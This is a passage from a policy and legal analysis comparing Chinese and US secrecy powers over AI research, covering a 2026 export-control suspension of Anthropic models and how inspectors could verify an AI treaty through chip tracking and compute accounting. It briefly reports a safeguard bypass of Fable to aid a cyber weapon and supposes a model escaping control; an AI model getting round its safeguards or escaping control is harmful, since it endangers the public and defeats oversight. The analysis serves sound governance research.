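Very few of the new orders are what officials call "John Doe" orders, which fall on people with no link to the government. There were 25 in fiscal 2023, none in 2024 and 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists considers such orders constitutionally suspect because they stop a private citizen or business from speaking. It also notes that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders don't know how widely the law applies. An AI company can avoid an order by keeping its method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

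The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reaches further by making all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons "Restricted Data" unless officials have declassified it, under the definition in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the definition covers it before any official has seen it, even if a private citizen worked it out alone.

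The energy secretary or deputy secretary must personally make any decision to classify private work, and must do so in writing, under the regulation published in the eCFR. The Energy Department must then announce the decision in the government's official gazette, though it need not give any details (CustomsMobile's *§ 1045.90*), so even the broadest American secrecy power over private research should leave a small public record.

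In 1979, the government used the Act to obtain a temporary injunction that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing a description of how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that the Act could also apply to an AI model that gives instructions for building a bomb, even if the model pieced them together from public sources. That would cover a narrow but dangerous ability, not frontier training in general.

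In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but they also call such classification a classic "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it is published. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. Congress could pass a "born secret" law for AI, but companies and researchers would almost certainly challenge it.

### Anthropic's eighteen days under export control

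Export law is the US government's quickest way to restrict private AI work. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending controlled technology abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing that technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to the foreigner's home country. The department can also immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule or consulting anyone.

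On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received one of these letters about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with weaker abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, according to the America First Policy Institute. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone.

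According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

The two sides disagreed about what had prompted it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official complained that the company's response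 had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said this had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that rival models such as GPT-5.5 could find them too. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

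The letter also relied on what Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called an unprecedented use of export law. It cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule against helping military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner.

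Lawyers also doubted that using a model online is an export. Commerce had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic has released no technology, because a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or the source code. The government could answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. The essay counters that the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though someone could reverse-engineer its source code with enough work.

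Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework plausible. In his view, export law clearly covers model weights and might also cover dangerous answers that help someone build a controlled item. The order was therefore easier to justify legally when applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers who handled the weights than to a Canadian customer.

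On 23 June, Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software and has staff in Canada, sued the US government in federal court in Washington (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). Three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some "trusted partners" from the limits on Mythos, but not from those on Fable. On 30 June he withdrew all the limits, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The withdrawal did not settle whether online access is an export.

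China's draft export rules would not restrict API access to restricted models, so on this point the United States claimed more power in its letter than China does in its draft. But the letter only made the models unavailable. Their existence was still public knowledge, and customers had been using Fable until that day.

### The two systems side by side

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who may classify | Central, provincial and larger city bodies, and organisations they authorise | The president, the vice-president, agency heads and federal officials with written authority |
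| Reach over private research | Clear for work tied to the state; indirect and contestable for a company's own research | Contract and grant work; a company's own research only through nuclear, patent or export law |
| Retroactive classification | Possible for unpublished work, but not for what is lawfully public | Possible for unreleased government information; after an official release, only if the agency head approves and officials can recover the information discreetly |
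| Duration | Usually up to 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the level; officials can extend it | Usually 10 years, or up to 25; longer for some subjects. Patent orders last a year and are renewable |
| Court review | No role for courts in disputes over classification | No enforceable rights under the executive order, but courts hear challenges to orders against companies and to refusals to release records |
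| Maximum penalties | Life in prison, or death in the gravest cases, for passing secrets abroad | Life in prison, or death in rare cases, for spying for a foreign government; 20 years for wilful export violations |
| Travel limits | Approval for secrecy-bearing personnel; exit bans on security grounds; reported approvals for AI staff at private firms | Staff with security clearances report foreign trips, and some need permission; no known limits on other AI staff |
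| Press and legislature | The Party controls the news media, and the legislature rarely challenges it in public | Independent media; committees of Congress oversee secret programmes, mostly behind closed doors |

The Chinese and American systems are most alike in how they treat government work. Both have three levels of secrecy, apply those levels to material derived from classified information, and allow very long prison sentences for espionage. The United States has shorter formal time limits on secrecy, but the difference hardly matters because AI becomes outdated so quickly.

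Travel is the clearest difference. The State Department can revoke the passport of an American whose activities abroad seriously damage national security, a power the Supreme Court upheld in 1981. That power is much narrower than China's practice of requiring engineers without security clearances to get approval for holidays abroad. However, American AI companies employ many foreign engineers, and the deemed export rule gives Washington a form of control over them that Beijing has less need for. Rozenshtein warned that applying the rule to model weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

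### One discovery under both systems

Suppose a private laboratory with no government funding finds a way to train models that control groups of drones with a tenth of the computing power such training usually takes. The Chinese and American armed forces would both want the method, and each government would want to keep it from the other.

If the laboratory were in California, the executive order would not let the Pentagon classify the method, because the government neither owns nor controls it. The Atomic Energy Act would not apply to drones. If the laboratory applied for a patent, the Pentagon could have the Patent Office impose a secrecy order, but most AI companies would keep such a method as a trade secret rather than patent it. The Commerce Department could send a letter the same day barring the laboratory from sharing the method with foreign partners or its own foreign staff. A ban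 on publishing the method in the United States would be much harder to defend in court, for the reason Mark and Scher give.

The Pentagon's easiest course would be to offer the laboratory a contract. Work done under the contract could be kept secret, and the laboratory, having agreed to the terms, would have no reason to sue. It might also agree to keep the original method private. The public would learn of the discovery only if someone leaked it or the laboratory chose to disclose it.

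Chinese officials could press an AI laboratory in Hangzhou to apply for classification of its method, and any objection that the method was a trade secret would probably go to the secrecy administration. Officials could also tell the laboratory's engineers not to travel. But like the Pentagon, they would probably find it easier to contract with the laboratory.

If either laboratory had already published the method in full, its government would be too late to restrict it, because American export rules, like China's secrecy rules, exempt published research. If the laboratory signed a contract, an outsider might see nothing in either country. If it refused, the American company could announce the Commerce letter and go to court, as Anthropic's customer did, whereas a Chinese company that publicly fought the secrecy administration would take a much greater risk.

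### Is American secrecy easier to expose?

The US government also keeps parts of its AI policy secret, which could be cited as evidence that the two systems are equivalent. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before new models are released. Whether the order covers a model depends on the model's hacking ability, which officials measure with a classified test (R&D World). The government has also withheld the framework that explains how the scheme works, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

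RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that Washington's growing control over access to frontier AI allows little public debate and gives people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington little say. A free press and an active Congress also do not guarantee that secret American programmes will be exposed early. For example, the Air Force first flew the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 but did not acknowledge it until 1988. Under the executive order, an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists.

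The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies that went to court. In February and March 2026, before the dispute over Fable, the administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, which forced the government to give the court its reasons. Judge Rita Lin wrote that "the record is slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August she struck down the designation as a violation of the company's constitutional rights, and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Even Alibaba, a Chinese company, has won an injunction against some effects of the Pentagon's list.

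In the Anthropic dispute, the public knew about the order within hours and could read it within days. There is no comparable Chinese case. More than a year after the first reports about DeepSeek employees' passports, outsiders still don't know what legal power, if any, officials used.

China and the United States differ less in leaks than in lawsuits. Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times have learned from insiders about China's private talks on export controls or its travel limits. Their reports described what officials were considering or doing but did not reveal the underlying documents, and Beijing did not have to respond. American leaks are more useful because journalists can publish a leaked document, and judges and members of Congress can then demand an explanation.

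American secrecy is therefore easier to expose than Chinese secrecy when the government forces a company to act against its will. The difference is much smaller when the company cooperates, because nobody sues and everyone with access has signed a secrecy agreement. Members of Congress may know about such a programme but cannot freely discuss it. A secret frontier project would probably depend on willing companies in either country, so it might never come before an American court.

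### What American companies already keep private

American developers withhold much about their models without any government order. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the amount of computing used, citing competition and safety. In June 2026, the US government partly relaxed its limits on Mythos 5, which allowed Anthropic to supply the model to a set of organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another American developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had given the government. The developer described this as a short-term step, and Mayer Brown's account mentions no order requiring it.

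Security advice is also adding to the pressure for secrecy. RAND (2026) has extended its earlier work on protecting model weights to algorithmic secrets, the methods that improve training. Companies that follow such advice will tell outsiders less, even if they only want to prevent theft.

In some respects, the leading Chinese companies now disclose more about their models than leading American ones do. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and study its structure, whereas a foreign researcher can only send questions to Anthropic's models and read the answers. But Anthropic's employees can resign, criticise the company and travel abroad to talk about AI, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements, while DeepSeek's engineers may need permission to leave the country.

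## Whether international inspectors could work under these laws

Foreign inspectors in China would need Beijing's approval, which the secrets law allows officials to give. But if every visit needed separate approval, officials could refuse an inspection when it mattered most.

### What a treaty would have to change in Chinese law

Under the 2010 version of the secrets law, a Chinese organisation could give state secrets to foreigners only if a central or provincial department approved and the recipient signed a confidentiality agreement. The current version leaves the procedure to separate rules.

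A treaty could give approval in advance, both for sharing secrets and for opening secret sites. Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify any treaty whose terms differ from Chinese statutes. Ratification would bind China internationally, but a data-centre manager would still want to know what domestic law allowed. China would need implementing legislation with at least the following:

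- a list of sites open to inspection, and a procedure for adding sites that Beijing had not declared
- standing permission to show inspectors certain records, such as chip counts, electricity use and training logs
- an exception to the security assessment for important data, which the 2025 data regulations do not make for treaties
- immunity for inspectors from arrest, searches and exit bans, covering their notes and devices as well
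- a rule that Chinese staff who answer inspectors truthfully have not leaked secrets or assisted espionage
- a way for staff to contact inspectors without going through their employer or a ministry

The last two would be the hardest to make credible, because Chinese staff would stay within reach of the police after the inspectors went home. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis outside Iraq and to help their families leave with them. The Council imposed those terms on a weak state under threat of war, and China would be very unlikely to accept them. A more realistic treaty might let inspectors choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without officials in the room.

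China could not cite its secrets law to justify breaking a treaty it had ratified. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, rules out domestic law as a justification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Inspectors who were turned away from a building could then report a breach without proving what was inside.

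### Chemical and nuclear inspections in China

China already admits international inspectors to chemical and civilian nuclear sites. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and inspectors with immunity like that of diplomats have since visited its declared chemical sites. The convention's managed-access rules let inspectors check compliance without seeing unrelated secrets. In a short-notice "challenge" inspection, for example, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. China has also let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear facilities since 1989. The secrets law was in force throughout, so Beijing's consent was enough to override the usual restrictions.

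The two cases are less encouraging about sites that China does not want inspected. China chose which nuclear facilities to offer for inspection and did not include its weapons sites. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Methods that need China's cooperation and methods that do not

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that a country used its declared computing as it claims and that it has no undeclared large-scale computing. By "large-scale" they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. Foreign governments can investigate undeclared computing on their own, but can do little to check declared work unless the host lets them in.

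| Method | Does it need China's cooperation? | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Where large data centres are, and roughly how much power and cooling they have |
| Other national intelligence | No | Possibly the existence and purpose of a hidden project |
| Tracking chips | Partly; Chinese-made chips require access to factories | How many chips China has and where they went |
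| Inspecting data centres | Yes | How many chips a declared site holds, and whether they stay there |
| Accounting for computing time | Yes | How much of a site's work the declarations explain |
| Confidential checks on models | Yes | Whether a developer trained or tested a model as it said |
| Interviews | Yes | Whether engineers' accounts agree with the records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Mostly, because staff need legal protection | Whether insiders know of undeclared work |

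**National intelligence** is already in use and would continue under any agreement. American and Soviet arms treaties from 1972 onwards barred each country from interfering with the other's satellites, and an AI treaty could do the same. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. They rate intelligence from agents, intercepted messages and computer networks more highly, but note that third parties would find it hard to verify. Other governments might therefore not believe an American claim based on a secret source.

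Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because a developer can spread one training run over several sites, whereas only a few factories make advanced chips. The point about factories has become weaker for China. The Zhengzhou cluster alone has 100,000 Chinese-made chips, which don't appear in American export records. A reliable count would require access to the factories that make Huawei's and Sugon's chips, so Beijing would have to cooperate.

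Inspecting data centres needs no new technology. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start inspections immediately if they agreed to them.

**Accounting for computing time** would show what the chips had been doing. The operator keeps a register of every job, inspectors verify as many of the jobs as they can, and the hours left over set an upper limit on any undeclared work. Suppose a site has 50,000 chips like Huawei's Ascend 910C, and inspectors verify 95% of its work over 90 days:

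- Total time: 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours
- Time not verified: 5% of this, or 5.4 million chip-hours
- Training work per chip-hour, at 35% of peak speed: about 10^18 operations
- Largest possible undeclared run: about 5.4 × 10^24 operations

The inspectors could rule out an undeclared run of 10^26 operations at this site, but not one of 10^24, the limit proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. To rule out a run that small, they would have to verify more than 99% of the chip-hours. If the country had several such sites, they would also have to add up the unverified hours at all of them.

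The limit also determines how much foreign governments could find out on their own. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs a site that draws tens of megawatts. A run of 10^24 would need only about 460 of the same chips and less than a megawatt, and the building might look like any office block from above. The draft agreement would therefore require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 operations and ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. A treaty with such low limits would depend almost entirely on Chinese cooperation.

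**Confidential checks on models** would let inspectors test a developer's claims without taking its weights. For example, a developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, from which nobody could reconstruct the weights. Inspectors would later pick one interval, and a small computing cluster secured by both countries would repeat that stretch of training and report only whether the result matched the next fingerprint. The two countries could also test a finished model for dangerous abilities on chips that run only code both have approved and hide the weights from the tester.

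These checks would fit well with Chinese secrecy law, because a foreigner who learns only that two fingerprints match learns very little that could be called a state secret. The equipment isn't ready, though. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, developers could evade checks based on such devices or on features built into chips. In the meantime, inspectors could often make up for missing technology with more physical access, so an early agreement would require China to open more of its sites than a later one would.

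Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal undeclared work that no instrument was measuring. Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple enough to use now, but are unsure how well they would work. One engineer who told inspectors where to find a hidden cluster could help them more than months of routine visits. A lack of such reports would be much less informative in China, where engineers may fear prosecution and cannot easily leave the country before speaking.

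### Would an agreement drive the work into secrecy?

Some people object that limits on AI training would create secret projects. Chinese companies now train large models fairly openly because nobody forbids it. If a treaty banned such training, a government that wanted to continue would have to hide it, and Chinese law would give it the means to do so. Scher and Thiergart partly agree. They expect large runs to take place in a few big data centres if there are no restrictions, but they expect violators of a ban to work covertly, perhaps across many smaller sites.

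The history of biological weapons gives the objection some support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret programme. The treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet Union risked little by breaking it. The programme was also older than the treaty, so it is hard to tell whether the ban increased the secrecy or merely failed to stop the work.

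Inspections would make a hidden project harder to explain away. China currently has no duty to tell anyone about a cluster, so a satellite image of an unknown data centre is not proof of wrongdoing. If China had promised to declare every large site, the same image would be evidence of a violation.

The strength of the objection depends mainly on what the agreement forbids. If developers could train models of any size as long as they declared the runs and allowed safety tests, few would gain much from hiding them. A ban on all large runs would make a secret one far more valuable, because competitors would have stopped. It would also remove some of the signs of secret work that outsiders rely on now. For example, the draft superintelligence agreement would restrict research on better training methods, so many engineers would stop publishing to comply, and analysts could no longer treat their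 silence as a hint of classified work.

### Exempting military AI or covering it

An agreement that exempted military AI would be much easier to sign. Neither the Chinese nor the American armed forces would have to admit foreign inspectors, and China could follow its nuclear precedent by listing only civilian sites. But each government would decide what counted as military. A Chinese ministry could move a company's engineers to a PLA cluster, and inspectors would lose sight of their work without any rule being broken. The Pentagon could put a company's work off limits in the same way by signing a contract for it. Because civilian and military projects can use the same chips, people and methods, the exemption could cover the models that most worry the other side. It might also increase secrecy by giving officials a reason to call a civilian project military.

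If the agreement covered military AI, inspectors would have to enter some of the most secret sites in both countries. In China they would need approval from the Central Military Commission, which controls the PLA's secrecy rules. Managed access would help with the simplest tasks, such as counting chips in a hall after the hosts had covered everything else, or measuring its electricity use from outside. A machine like El Capitan, which the United States uses for nuclear weapons work, would be harder to inspect. Inspectors would need to confirm, without learning what it was calculating, that it was not training a large AI model. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate technical problem.

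A compromise would cover all large training runs, including military ones, but not what armed forces do with a finished model. Tuning a model takes so little computing that inspectors would have little chance of checking it anyway, but they could check a frontier training run. Each military would keep its data and its uses of AI private, but would have to declare its large clusters. This seems the most useful of the three designs, though both governments would still have to reveal military computing that they can now hide.

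### What each government would gain and lose

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, so Beijing might welcome a limit on training compute, which would restrict American developers more than Chinese ones. But declaring its chips would show Washington how well Chinese factories were producing chips under American export controls, and where tighter controls would hurt. Chinese officials would also worry that inspectors were spying, as American officials would about Chinese inspectors.

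The United States would learn more from inspections than China would, because lawsuits, leaks and a free press already reveal information about American companies. But it also has a lead in AI to protect. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said after the September 2026 summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a similar split in November. As Chinese models catch up, Washington has less of a lead to protect and more reason to find out what China is training.

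The United States would also have to open its own laboratories to inspectors, and American law poses obstacles too. When Congress implemented the chemical weapons treaty in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress put the same clause in an AI law, China would almost certainly demand an equivalent, and either government could then keep inspectors out of the sites that mattered most.

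### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

China and the United States have begun discussing AI risks but have not agreed to any inspections. According to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September 2026. At the summit in Washington from 23 to 25 September, Trump and Xi made the dialogue a standing arrangement and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

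Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers the AI dialogue in one short item, which says that it is for exchanging views on risks and benefits and that its next round was due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which is almost identical but calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither text mentions inspectors, declarations of computing power or access to laboratories. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

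The channel resembles a hotline, and its rules are still vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each government would have to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would carry only what a government chose to send, so Beijing could use it to warn Washington about a Chinese model that had escaped control, but it would not reveal a secret project that was going well.

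The dialogue could do more to prepare for inspections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If their experts agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, future inspectors would have a common method. It is unclear whether the November round took place. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel.

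The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, which inspectors would find the hardest part of military AI to check, because counting chips in a data centre would not show whether an officer had approved a strike.
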